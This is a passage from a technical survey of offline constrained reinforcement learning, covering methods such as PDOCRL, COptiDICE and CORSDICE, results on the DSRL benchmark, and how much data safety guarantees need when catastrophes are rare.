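PDOCRL, the method in Hong and Tewari's 2025 paper, extends the game with two copies of the occupancy measure to general function classes. A class W contains candidate density ratios, and a class F contains candidate Q-functions. The log provides the estimate

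L̂(w, π, Q) = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + average of w(s, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π) − Q(s, a) ].

The policy is one of the variables, so the algorithm can return it directly, without needing the extraction formula or the behaviour policy.

In the full linear program, every saddle point is optimal. Hong and Tewari prove that this can fail when the search is restricted to function classes, even if those classes contain the optimal solution. This can happen in both the standard program and the version with two copies.

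In a small example, the robot drives along a corridor to a second fork, where it can hand over the parcel or go down the stairs and fall. After the weighted constraint cost is subtracted from the reward, handing over is worth 1 and falling is worth −1. F contains only the optimal Q-function, which is 0.9 for driving along the corridor, 1 for handing over and −1 for falling. Let w be zero everywhere, and let π choose the stairs in every job.

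L is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because the zero weights remove every term except the value at the start. No other w and π can raise L above 0.09 with this Q, and no other Q in F would lower it. The combination is therefore a saddle point, although its policy sends the robot down the stairs every time.

Hong and Tewari remove these false saddle points by assuming all-policy realizability, meaning that F contains the true Q-function of every policy. In the example, F must now include the Q-function of the policy that falls, whose value at the start is −0.9. Choosing it lowers L from 0.09 to −0.09, so the old combination is no longer a saddle point.

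The general proof takes one line. At any saddle point (x̂, π̂, Q̂),

(1 − γ) J_R(π*) = L(d*, π*, Q̂) ≤ L(x̂, π̂, Q̂) ≤ L(x̂, π̂, Q^{π̂}) = (1 − γ) J_R(π̂).

The two equalities are the identities from the start of this section. The inequalities hold because, at a saddle point, no other x and π can raise L and no other Q can lower it. With constraints, the argument uses the priced reward instead of R.

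Earlier work, including the 2022 paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, dealt with false saddle points by adding a penalty for deviating from the data distribution. The penalty makes the solution unique but also shifts it away from the optimum, and reducing the shift takes more data. Another method kept the 1/ε² rate but required auxiliary function classes and solving an intractable max-min problem.

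All-policy realizability, which PDCA also assumes, can require a very large function class F. If the robot has A actions in each of S states, there are A^S deterministic policies, and in the worst case each has a different Q-function. The logarithm of |F| could then be as large as S ln A. The assumption is practical only when the Q-functions of different policies share a structure that keeps F small.

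### PDOCRL's algorithm and theorem

PDOCRL alternates three updates similar to those of the linear algorithm. It updates w with a no-regret method, changes the policy with an exponential update, and selects Q by minimising over F. Constraints add the multipliers as variables. The exponential update generates the policies, so the designer need not specify a policy class.

Hong and Tewari call the method oracle-efficient, meaning that it makes a moderate number of calls to optimisation routines. Each call solves a simpler problem than the min-max problem for PDCA's critics, but the routines can still be hard to implement exactly for neural networks.

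The theorem needs coverage of one optimal policy, a W that contains its density ratio, and all-policy realizability. In unnormalised units, the number of records needed to come within ε of the best reward and of the threshold grows as

(C*)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

leaving out the logarithms of the class sizes and the slack. The slack still matters, because the multipliers can make the priced reward about 1/φ times as large as the reward, and the number of records grows with the square of that range. Including 1/φ² gives about 4 × 10¹² records for the robot at ε = 0.05, about a hundredth of what the linear algorithm needs.

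Chen and colleagues' lower bound for the tabular setting grows in proportion to C*, so it may be possible to improve PDOCRL's dependence on coverage.

### The worst dynamics in a set

The guarantees so far apply if the building still behaves as it did when the robots recorded the log. *Robust* methods allow the dynamics to change. *Robust Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* introduced one such method, CROP-VI, in 2025. It covers all dynamics within a total-variation ball, meaning those that move at most a fixed share of a nominal model's transition probability to other states. The learned policy must meet the constraint under the worst dynamics in the ball and earn nearly the best worst-case reward.

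CROP-VI estimates a linear model from logged data and plans against the worst case. It lowers uncertain rewards, as pessimistic methods do, but treats the constraint optimistically. Unlike PEDI's penalised cost, an optimistic estimate cannot certify that a policy meets the constraint, but the paper proves that the learned policy is feasible under the worst-case model. It also bounds the lost reward under partial or full feature coverage, and this bound degrades gradually if the true dynamics are not exactly linear.

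A ball of fixed size can make very small thresholds impossible to meet. Suppose the ball allows 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step to move to any state, including one where the robot has fallen. Over 100 steps, the worst-case probability of a fall is then at least 9.5 per cent for every policy, even one that stays far from the stairs, so no policy could meet a limit of 1 per cent. The designer would have to shrink the ball or exclude physically impossible transitions.

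Robust constraints can also break strong duality, which lets a penalty on cost replace the constraint. When the dynamics are known and some policy satisfies the constraint with slack, the right Lagrange multiplier makes the maximum of the Lagrangian equal to the best permitted reward. When the dynamics are only known to lie in a set, the worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for cost, and the Lagrangian's maximum can then differ from the best permitted reward.

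Consider a robot that may visit two stops, without discounting. Delivering at the first earns 0.6 and costs 0.5. Delivering at the second earns 0.9 and costs 1. If the robot skips the first stop, it always reaches the second. If it delivers at the first, the set of dynamics allows any probability of reaching the second. Let a and b be the probabilities that the robot delivers at the first and second stops when it gets there. Then

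worst-case reward = 0.6a + 0.9(1 − a)b and worst-case cost = 0.5a + b.

The reward is lowest if an early delivery always ends the trip, and the cost is highest if it never does. With a cost limit of 0.75, the best policy skips the first stop and delivers at the second with probability 0.75, for a reward of 0.675. The maximum of the Lagrangian is at least 0.75 for every multiplier λ, and equals 0.75 at λ = 0.6. This leaves a gap of 0.075 between the two values, even though a robot that never delivers stays well below the cost limit.

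In this example, a mixture policy closes the gap. If the robot delivers only at the first stop in half of its jobs and only at the second in the other half, its worst-case reward and worst-case cost are both 0.75. A single policy that randomises in each state could reproduce the visits of any mixture if the dynamics were known, but when many dynamics are possible, the right randomisation depends on which dynamics are the true ones. A robust primal-dual method can therefore find a good mixture even when no single policy is as good.

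### The methods from 2019 to 2026

In the table, ε is an error that shrinks as the log grows, provided the listed assumptions hold. The bounds that allow no violation also require slack.

| Method | Coverage | Function-class assumption | Computation | Form of the cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' algorithm (2019) | Full | Bellman completeness | Repeated regressions | J_C ≤ τ + ε + a term that shrinks as the price budget grows |
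| PEDI (2021) | None for the certificate, partial for the rate | Linear model with known features | Backward induction | J_C ≤ a penalised cost computed from the log; also J_C ≤ τ + ε |
| DPDL (2022) | Partial | None, because it uses tables | One record per update | J_C ≤ τ |
| PDCA (2023) | Full | Q-functions of all policies, density ratio of an optimal policy, accurate evaluation routine | Min-max problems, intractable in general | J_C ≤ τ + ε, or J_C ≤ τ with a margin |
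| Hong and Tewari's linear algorithm (2024) | Partial, by density ratio or features | Linear transitions, rewards and costs | Efficient | J_C ≤ τ + ε, or J_C ≤ τ if the log covers a second policy |
| POCC (2024) | Partial | Optimal density ratio, signs of all flow errors, known behaviour policy | Gradient steps | g(d) ≤ τ + ε for a convex g |
| WSAC (2024) | Reference policy only | Value functions and importance weights | Actor-critic with a no-regret update | J_C ≤ cost of the reference policy + ε |
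| PDOCRL (2025) | Partial | Q-functions of all policies, density ratio of an optimal policy | Efficient, given optimisation routines | J_C ≤ τ + ε |
| CROP-VI (2025) | Partial or full, by features | Linear model, with a bound for misspecification | Model-based planning | Worst-case J_C ≤ τ over a set of dynamics |

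## 2022 to 2026: what benchmark tests show about constraint cost

The algorithms the theorems cover are hard to run exactly with neural networks, so researchers test approximations on simulated robots and compare them with deep-learning methods that have no proven bound on J_C. Some of the deep-learning methods stay closer to the cost limit than PDCA does.

### Methods without a guarantee

The simplest method, BC-Safe (behaviour cloning on safe data), discards every recorded episode whose total cost exceeded the limit and trains a network to copy the actions in the rest. It does not require estimating a new policy's cost, but it needs enough safe episodes in the log and cannot improve much on their reward.

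The constrained decision transformer (CDT) also learns by imitation. This sequence model predicts the next action from the recent history, a target reward and a target cost, so the user can change the cost limit without retraining. Hong and colleagues suspect that it does well in tests because its actions can depend on the history as well as the current state.

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) learns value functions and penalises actions unlike those in the log by overestimating their cost. PEDI uses the same idea, but CPQ has no error bars that anyone has proved valid.

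COptiDICE searches over density ratios, as POCC and PDOCRL do. It solves the linear program over occupancy measures with an added penalty for moving away from the data distribution. Each record then gets a weight that increases with

[R − λC + γν(s′) − ν(s)]/α,

where ν is a learned state value and α is the strength of the penalty. The weight is never negative. A second network copies the logged actions in proportion to these weights, and that network is the policy.

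The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates J_C. *COptiDICE* points out that errors in this estimate do more harm than errors in the reward estimates. A learner can choose good actions from reward estimates that only rank them correctly, but the threshold applies to the absolute size of the cost. The method therefore replaces the average with the highest estimated cost that any allowed reweighting of the records can give. A reweighting is allowed if it keeps the flow equations balanced and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the log, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε.

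Ignoring the flow equations, suppose 1 per cent of the weighted records have a cost of 1 and the rest have none. With ε = 0.01, the worst reweighting raises the cost estimate from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If no record has a cost, the worst case is zero for every ε, because reweighting cannot add events missing from the log. PEDI would assign the maximum cost to an action without records. CoinDICE, an earlier method, sets ε according to the number of records, which gives a confidence limit that is valid for large logs. COptiDICE takes the density ratio as given and leaves ε to the user, so its upper bound is not guaranteed to hold.

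The upper bound still helped in tests. *COptiDICE* reports 10,000 runs on small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. Staying close to the data reduced violations when the logging policy had a cost of 0.09, but did harm when it had a cost of 0.11. In the latter case, every method without the upper bound violated the limit severely. The version with the bound generally met the limit, though it gave up some reward when the log was small.

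### The DSRL benchmark

Most later tests use DSRL (Datasets for Safe RL), a public collection of logs that Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It contains more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks in three simulators. For each task, they trained several online algorithms under a range of cost limits, pooled the episodes, and removed some wherever many had nearly the same total reward and cost. The resulting logs suit imitation because they include skilled low-cost behaviour alongside reckless behaviour.

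The normalised cost is a policy's average total cost divided by the limit, so a value of 1 is at the limit. The normalised reward is 0 at the lowest total reward recorded for the task and 1 at the highest. Both totals are undiscounted, although most of the theorems bound a discounted cost.

Liu and colleagues train each method with three cost limits and three random seeds, run each of the nine resulting policies for 20 episodes, and average the results. Hong and colleagues and *FAWAC* (2024) both use limits of 10, 20 and 40 on the Bullet tasks, which simulate balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. Averaging across limits can obscure a violation. For example, if a policy ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 17, dividing that cost by each limit gives 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43. These average 0.99, so the benchmark counts the policy as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by 70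 per cent.

The benchmark's random seeds change the training run but not the logged dataset, so its results cannot test the theorems' confidence level 1 − δ, which is a probability over random draws of that dataset.

Liu and colleagues found that BC-Safe stayed within the cost limit on most tasks but earned little reward. CDT usually earned more, with average normalised costs close to 1. CPQ's normalised cost ranged from an average of 0.05 in a driving simulator to 12.51 on a task in which a car must press buttons. Liu and colleagues attribute such variation to errors in the estimated cost. Underestimating the cost almost removes the penalty, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious to earn much reward.

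Copying safe episodes does not guarantee a safe policy either. BC-Safe had a normalised cost of 3.25 on one of the driving tasks. A small copying error can take the car to a position that no safe episode contains, and the network was not trained on what to do there. *FAWAC* also uses a harder version of the logs, which sets the limit at 20 and drops 90 per cent of the episodes with a total cost of 30 or less, leaving few safe episodes to copy.

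### PDCA above the limit

Hong and colleagues tested PDCA on Bullet tasks and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper.

| Task | PDCA reward | PDCA cost | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | COptiDICE reward | COptiDICE cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.22 | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 5.04 |
| AntRun | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| BallCircle | 0.63 | 2.29 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.61 |
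| BallRun | 0.55 | 3.38 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 3.52 |
| CarCircle | 0.22 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 3.14 |

PDCA stayed within the limit on AntRun and exceeded it on the other four tasks. For a policy that ignores the limit, a score of 3.53 corresponds to a total cost of about 60 per episode. Hong and colleagues conclude that CPQ and COptiDICE generally do not beat PDCA on both reward and cost, but CPQ beats it on both in BallCircle and CarCircle. They describe their evaluation totals as discounted. If so, PDCA's undiscounted costs were higher, since costs are never negative.

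These results do not contradict the theorem, because the program differs from the algorithm in the proof at nearly every step. The proof requires the best critic in the whole function class for each policy, whereas the program takes one gradient step on a batch of 512 records. The program also uses the enlarged class of density ratios, which brings back the double-sampling problem.

The program replaces the evaluation routine that sets the weight on constraint cost with another network. That network is trained on the same batch of data with the same flawed error measure, and nothing bounds its error.

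The theorem caps the Lagrange multiplier at 1 + 1/φ, where φ is the normalised slack. Hong and colleagues tried caps of 2, 5 and 10. The slack cannot exceed the cost limit, so with a discounted limit of 10 and γ = 0.99, φ is at most 0.1 and the theorem's cap is at least 11. A lower cap can still work, but only if it is above the true multiplier λ*.

Hong and colleagues' implementation follows the proof most closely in the policy it returns. They approximate the mixture policy by saving a policy every 2,500 iterations and averaging the saved policies' scores. But the theorem also assumes that the dataset covers every candidate policy, which may not hold because a policy network can represent behaviour absent from the dataset.

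### PDOCRL and the price of caution

PDOCRL's theorem needs coverage of only one optimal policy, and its program had much lower costs. Ko and colleagues report these averages over eight Bullet tasks:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all episodes | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| BC-Safe | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

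PDOCRL was the only method whose average cost was below 1 on every task, but it earned little or no reward on half of them: 0.10 on DroneRun, 0.03 on AntRun, 0.00 on AntCircle and −0.26 on DroneCircle, where BC-Safe earned 0.56 within the limit. On the other four tasks, its average reward was a competitive 0.63.

Individual runs can also exceed the cost limit of 1 when the average is below it. On DroneRun, PDOCRL's average cost was 0.84, with a reported spread of ±1.01. Values between 0 and 1 with that average can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.4, so some values must have been over the limit. The same holds for BallRun, where the cost was 0.86 ± 0.82.

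Another weakness of the comparison is that the methods may have been tested under different conditions. The main text gives 20 evaluation episodes per policy, but the appendix gives 10 for PDOCRL and 20 for the other methods. The appendix also gives cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for all methods, twice those that Hong and colleagues and *FAWAC* used on Bullet tasks. If the older scores came from limits of 10, 20 and 40, PDOCRL had an easier test, because doubling the limit halves the cost score for the same behaviour. Doubling PDOCRL's cost scores would raise BallRun and DroneRun to about 1.7 and its average to 0.60, still below BC-Safe's.

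In an ablation, Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL's main design choice, treating the policy as a separate variable, by comparing it with a variant that first learns density ratios and then extracts a policy from them. The variant's average reward was −0.22 and its average cost was 1.96. On CarRun, PDOCRL had a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.11, while the variant had a reward of −0.59 and a cost of 4.63. On the two Ant tasks, however, the variant earned slightly more reward and also stayed within the cost limit. Ko and colleagues also prove that the weighted copying step used in COptiDICE can fail in a problem with two states and two actions. Even with weights that would give an optimal policy if the data distribution were known, copying from a finite log returns a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink as the log grows.

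PDOCRL's program also departs from its theorem in three ways. It caps density ratios at 10, while the delivery robot's best permitted policy needs a ratio of 20. It sets the slack φ to 1, which is possible only if the limit permits the maximum cost at every step. It also returns the last policy instead of a mixture, and for the delivery robot the last policy could be the one that always takes the shortcut.

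### Faster methods and their cost estimates

Later versions of the density-ratio approach simplify training by ignoring the part of the gradient that passes through the value of the next state. They earn more reward on large problems, but Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that this simplification invalidates the cost estimate. The weights no longer satisfy the flow equations. They compare the two policies' action probabilities within each state but do not account for how often the new policy reaches that state.

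Suppose the delivery robot incurs its cost one step after the fork, while driving along a stairwell corridor that the logging policy entered in 1 per cent of jobs and a new policy always enters. Both policies drive on once inside the corridor, so the weight there is 1. The estimate therefore equals the logging policy's cost, which is a hundredth of the new policy's true cost. Kim and colleagues report that the constrained version of such a method completely failed to satisfy the cost limit. Their own method, CORSDICE, solves a second optimisation problem to recover how often the new policy visits each state, and multiplies the two sets of weights. They report that it estimates costs accurately and achieves the best results to date on DSRL.

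*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, October 2025) uses the game of Le and colleagues, but its method, O3SRL, allows any ordinary offline learner in place of fitted Q iteration. The paper proves that the averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium, with an error equal to the learner's error plus the average regret of the Lagrange multipliers. The practical version chooses among a few fixed multipliers with a bandit algorithm, which tries options repeatedly and favours those that have worked best. This version takes only a few gradient steps per round and does not run a separate off-policy evaluation.

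Chemingui and colleagues report that two values of the Lagrange multiplier λ were enough for state-of-the-art results on DSRL tasks, including tasks with small cost limits, and that using more than five brought little further gain. However, the paper's theory wrongly treats any positive ceiling on λ as equivalent to no ceiling. If the delivery robot's λ is capped at 0.05, which is below its λ* of 0.09, always taking the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.86 and always taking the hallway is worth 0.82. The shortcut and λ = 0.05 therefore form an exact equilibrium, even though the shortcut incurs five times the permitted cost.

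Dropping the evaluation step doesn't remove the need for accurate evaluation, because the analysis of the practical version assumes that the offline learner supplies an estimate of its policy's value that is correct on average. The earlier methods struggled to obtain such an estimate for policies that leave the data.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the episodes that a network copies but makes no formal claim about the network's cost. The method learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips and selects the episodes that score above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, a reviewer labels 200 randomly chosen episodes as within or over the cost budget. An exact statistical test then uses these labels to find a cut-off at which, with 90 per cent confidence, at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget. If no cut-off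 passes, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

The method certified a selection on four of fifteen DSRL tasks. Including the uncertified selections, the resulting policies had an average cost within the budget on twelve tasks, as many as BC-Safe, which needs a label for every episode. CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks even when its target cost was set to one fifth of the budget, but stayed within the budget after retraining on the certified selection.

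The remaining failures show that the data constrain the policy only loosely. On PointButton2, Haroon and Fleming measured an average cost of 32.9 for BC-Safe, with a 95 per cent interval of ±2.6, although every episode it copied had a cost of 25 or less. On Swimmer, their own method had an average cost of 59 ± 62 over five seeds, against a budget of 20.

The certificate also allows up to one episode in four to go over budget, which is far too many if going over budget would be catastrophic. If every labelled episode in a large selection is within budget, nine labels are enough to certify the selection at 25 per cent, but certifying it at 1 per cent takes 230, more than the reviewer labels in total.

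### What twenty episodes can reveal

The benchmark limits apply to total cost, so a catastrophe that happens once adds little to it. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a robot that crashes in every episode has a normalised cost of 0.05 under a limit of 20, which is lower than PDOCRL's average.

Giving the crash its own indicator cost and a threshold of 0.01 makes the measurement relevant, but there are then too few episodes to test whether a policy meets the threshold. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 episodes without a crash, which would give a measured cost of zero. With 95 per cent confidence, 20 episodes without a crash rule out only crash probabilities above 13.9 per cent, and 10 episodes rule out only those above 25.9 per cent.

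| Upper limit on crash probability | Episodes needed, if none has a crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply only to a single policy that the operator chooses before counting crashes. Choosing the policy with the fewest crashes afterwards favours policies that avoided them by luck. Pooling all nine policies from a benchmark task gives 180 episodes, but even if none has a crash, the result bounds only the average crash probability across the nine policies, and the operator will deploy just one.

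For each policy, a report on a rare event should give the number of episodes, the number in which the event happened, and an exact upper confidence limit on its probability. For graded costs, it should give the share of episodes over the limit at each threshold and seed, because a normalised average cost of 0.84 can occur even when 84 per cent of episodes reach the limit. To test a theorem about J_C, the report should compare the measured cost with the learner's estimate from the log, and repeat the comparison on many newly drawn logs.

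## Rare catastrophes: how much data a small threshold demands

Suppose the operator of a delivery robot will accept a fall down the stairs in at most one job in a hundred. A fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so the threshold is τ = 0.01. The learning theorems cover this case, but the number of records they require grows very quickly as τ shrinks. Testing a finished policy on separate data can take far fewer records, under different assumptions.

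### The theorem at a threshold of one per cent

PDCA's main theorem requires a number of records proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²), where φ/(1 − γ) is the slack. If costs are non-negative, the slack cannot exceed the threshold τ, so φ is at most (1 − γ)τ.

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, φ is at most 0.0001. If the designer sets ε to 0.005, half the threshold, the three factors multiply to at least

10⁸ × 10⁸ × 4 × 10⁴ = 4 × 10²⁰,

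before coverage and logarithms. A million robots that each logged one record per second would need about 13 million years to collect that many. If the safest policy still falls in 0.5 per cent of jobs, the slack halves and the figure quadruples. If the designer lowers τ and keeps ε at half of it, the figure grows as 1/τ⁴, so a threshold of 0.001 gives 4 × 10²⁴.

This calculation uses a sufficient condition with an unstated constant, so it does not prove that anyone needs that much data. Hong and colleagues ran PDCA with a threshold of 0.01 on two simulated walking robots, using logs of 3,000 trajectories. On the four-legged robot, PDCA earned about as much reward as COptiDICE, which tended to exceed the threshold. However, each measurement averaged only five runs, so one unsafe step near the start of one run would raise the average to about 0.2, twenty times the threshold.

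Much of the 4 × 10²⁰ also comes from requiring accuracy in the reward. The theorem uses the same ε for both errors, and total rewards can reach 100, so ε = 0.005 allows a loss of only 0.005 per cent of the maximum. Allowing a larger loss reduces the data needed. With the multiplier bounded by B = 2/φ, the inequality v ≤ ξ/(B − λ*) limits the violation v to φξ, where ξ is the permitted loss of reward. If ξ = 1, the violation is at most 0.0001 and the factors come to about 4 × 10¹⁶. This is ten thousand times less data for a tighter bound on falls, but still far more than any fleet could record.

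### Lower bounds at the same threshold

The known lower bounds show how much less data a better algorithm might need. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, coverage and the numbers of states and actions.

| Result | Guarantee | Factors | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDCA, sufficient | Violation up to ε | 1/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| DPDL, sufficient | No violation | 1/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²) | 4 × 10²⁰ |
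| Offline lower bound | Small violation | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Simulator lower bound | No violation | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²), with ζ = τ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Chen and colleagues' offline lower bound is ten billion times smaller than PDCA's figure, mostly because it does not contain the slack. The gap may come from a loose analysis, PDCA's more general function classes, or a lower bound that is too weak. For a guarantee of no violation, the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learning with a simulator is only a hundred times smaller than DPDL's figure. At this threshold, a general guarantee of zero violation together with nearly optimal reward therefore requires a very large amount of data, even with perfect coverage.

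Both lower bounds concern the hardest problems in a broad class, in which costs can accumulate over a whole job. A fall that counts once is easier to estimate, because if its probability is about 0.01, the variance of its indicator is also about 0.01. The simulator lower bound comes from problems in which the learner must know the cost to within roughly (1 − γ)ζε, here 5 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes of a policy would estimate its fall probability to that precision. The lower bounds therefore do not determine how much data a particular robot needs, and a robot with one choice at a fork needs much less.

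### A log without a single fall

A log from a careful controller may contain no falls. Hong and colleagues assume that the cost function is known and only the transition rule is unknown, whereas Chen and colleagues' learner gets costs from the records. A known cost function assigns a cost of 1 to the bottom of the stairs, but it doesn't show how often passing the stairwell leads there. A learner that has to infer costs from a log without falls also can't distinguish the bottom of the stairs from a harmless state.

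In both cases, every recorded cost is zero. The zero function then satisfies the value equation exactly on every record, and fitted Q evaluation returns it if it starts from zero and the function class contains it. Reweighting the records cannot change this. The multiplier falls towards zero, as it did for the untried lift, and the constraint has no effect.

Suppose the cautious controller, which takes the shortcut in one job out of a hundred, completes 1,000 jobs without a fall. With 95 per cent confidence, its risk of a fall is below 0.3 per cent per job. But the log contains only about ten passes by the stairwell, and ten safe passes are compatible with a risk of up to 25.9 per cent per pass. If the hallway is harmless, a policy that takes the shortcut in 20 per cent of jobs could lead to a fall in up to 5.2 per cent of them, about five times the threshold.

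Penalised estimates account for this uncertainty, but the penalties can be so large that no policy passes. With the penalty of 1.5/√(N + 1) from the goods lift example, 1,000 safe trips by one route give a penalised cost of 0.047. It takes 22,499 safe trips to bring that cost down to 0.01. In a job with 100 risky steps, the penalties add up, so each must be at most 0.0001 to keep the total within 0.01. That requires 225 million records per step.

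Hoeffding's inequality causes much of this waste, because it allows for the largest possible variance. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance, needs about 860 safe trips for the single route. An exact calculation for a yes-or-no event needs 299, the same number as for crash-free benchmark episodes.

### The zero-failure bound

That exact calculation also works for whole jobs, however many steps they have. Suppose a policy completes n independent jobs without a fall. If its fall probability were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit

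p ≤ 1 − 0.05^{1/n}, or roughly 3/n.

For 300 jobs, the limit is 0.994 per cent. If one job ends in a fall, the operator needs 473 jobs for a limit of 1 per cent.

The gap between this requirement and 4 × 10²⁰ is partly due to a difference in task: the theorem guarantees finding a nearly optimal policy, while the test only checks an existing one. But the test needs no function class, slack or correction for discounting, and it works for any policy chosen beforehand, including those from the deep-learning methods that have no theorem. An operator who tests ten candidates and deploys one that passes can require 99.5 per cent confidence for each, which raises the requirement from 299 safe jobs per candidate to 528.

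Running the policy is dangerous, however, because a policy with a 1 per cent risk has a 95 per cent chance of falling at least once in 300 jobs. The test relies on this high chance of a fall to detect unsafe policies. When a single fall is unacceptable, the operator can only run the trial in a simulator or with someone ready to catch the robot. The test also rejects many good policies. A policy with a 0.5 per cent risk completes 300 jobs without a fall only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.1 per cent risk does so 74 per cent of the time.

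### Testing a new policy on old episodes

The operator can avoid running the new policy by reweighting held-out episodes from the old one. Each episode's importance weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If W is the largest possible weight, the new policy's fall probability is at most W times the old policy's. With no falls in n old episodes, the upper limit on the new policy's fall probability is about 3W/n.

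The delivery robot makes one choice per job. Raising the share of shortcuts from 1 to 20 per cent gives W = 20, so the operator needs 5,990 jobs under the old policy without a fall. Most robots make many choices per job, and the ratios for those choices multiply. The next table assumes that the new policy makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did.

| Choices per job | Largest weight W | Jobs without a fall for a 1% limit |
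|---|---|---|
| 0 (same policy) | 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 776 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 2,014 |
| 50 | 117 | 35,000 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 4.1 million |
| 200 | 190 million | 57 billion |

W describes the worst case, but typical errors can also grow exponentially with the number of steps H. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of a standard importance-sampling estimate can grow as 2^H. A popular variant with lower variance can need on the order of 2^H trajectories to reduce its error by a constant factor. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that under mild assumptions the variance of whole-episode weighting always grows exponentially with H.

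With continuous actions, W can be infinite even for one step. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) therefore uses a confidence bound that only requires the weights to have finite variance. The bound widens with the Rényi divergence, which measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's.

Using density ratios can reduce the variance's growth from exponential to quadratic in the horizon. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove this for some problems but also give a two-step example in which exact density ratios raise the variance from 0.23 to 0.32. Density ratios can also improve the zero-failure bound, since 5,990 safe jobs are enough for jobs of any length if no ratio at any step exceeds 20. The operator can compute action probabilities from the two policies, but density ratios also depend on the unknown transition rule. Assuming a bound on them is the same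 as making the coverage assumption in the learning theorems.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) does not use weights. It finds the Q-functions in a chosen class that are consistent with the logged data and reports the highest and lowest values among them. This interval is valid only if the class contains the true Q-function, so the method again requires realizability.

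### Cutting off the long tail

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) develops a test for weighted episodes with moderate horizons. It scales each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the episode's importance weight, and averages the results to estimate the new policy's return.

Their example is mountain car, a standard simulated task, with 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, while the largest observed one was about 316 and the average was 0.191. They computed four lower bounds on the return at 95 per cent confidence:

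| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson, based on the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| Their truncated Bernstein bound | 0.154 |

The new bound replaces every weighted return above a cut-off c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true return. One twentieth of the data is used to choose the cut-off, and the rest is used to compute the bound. In mountain car, the best cut-off was around 100.

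For a catastrophe, the operator needs an upper bound on cost, but truncating weighted costs would make the policy look safer than it is. Truncation errs towards caution if each episode is instead scored 1 when it ends safely and 0 when it does not. Subtracting a lower bound on the probability of safety from 1 then gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

The same choice also handles actions missing from the log. If a policy sends half its jobs by a goods lift that never appears in the log, the weighted average of recorded falls leaves out those jobs and can be zero. The weighted average of safe jobs is at most 0.5 in expectation, so every lift trip counts as a fall in the test. Thomas and his co-authors prove more generally that missing actions can only lower the expected estimate of a non-negative return.

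In mountain car, the bound is still 0.037 below the average with 100,000 trajectories, which is too wide a gap to confirm a fall probability below 1 per cent. A second experiment used a simulator built from a large company's website, where the policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The new policy earned 0.086 clicks per user and the old one 0.0765, a difference of about 0.01. Confirming that the new policy was better took 2 million trajectories.

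Approximate intervals need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier evidence that bootstrapping, which resamples the observed episodes to estimate the error, can need a tenth as much data as exact bounds. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that practitioners usually replace strict intervals with normal approximations because the strict ones are too pessimistic.

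These shortcuts can fail completely for rare events. Resampling a log without falls only produces more logs without falls, so the bootstrap's upper limit on the risk is 0. Student's t-test also gives a limit of 0, even after only two episodes, because the sample's standard deviation is 0. A policy with a 2 per cent risk of falling on each job completes 100 jobs without a fall 13 per cent of the time. Each time, a t-test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent would wrongly pass the policy as meeting a 1 per cent threshold.

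### Algorithms that may return no solution

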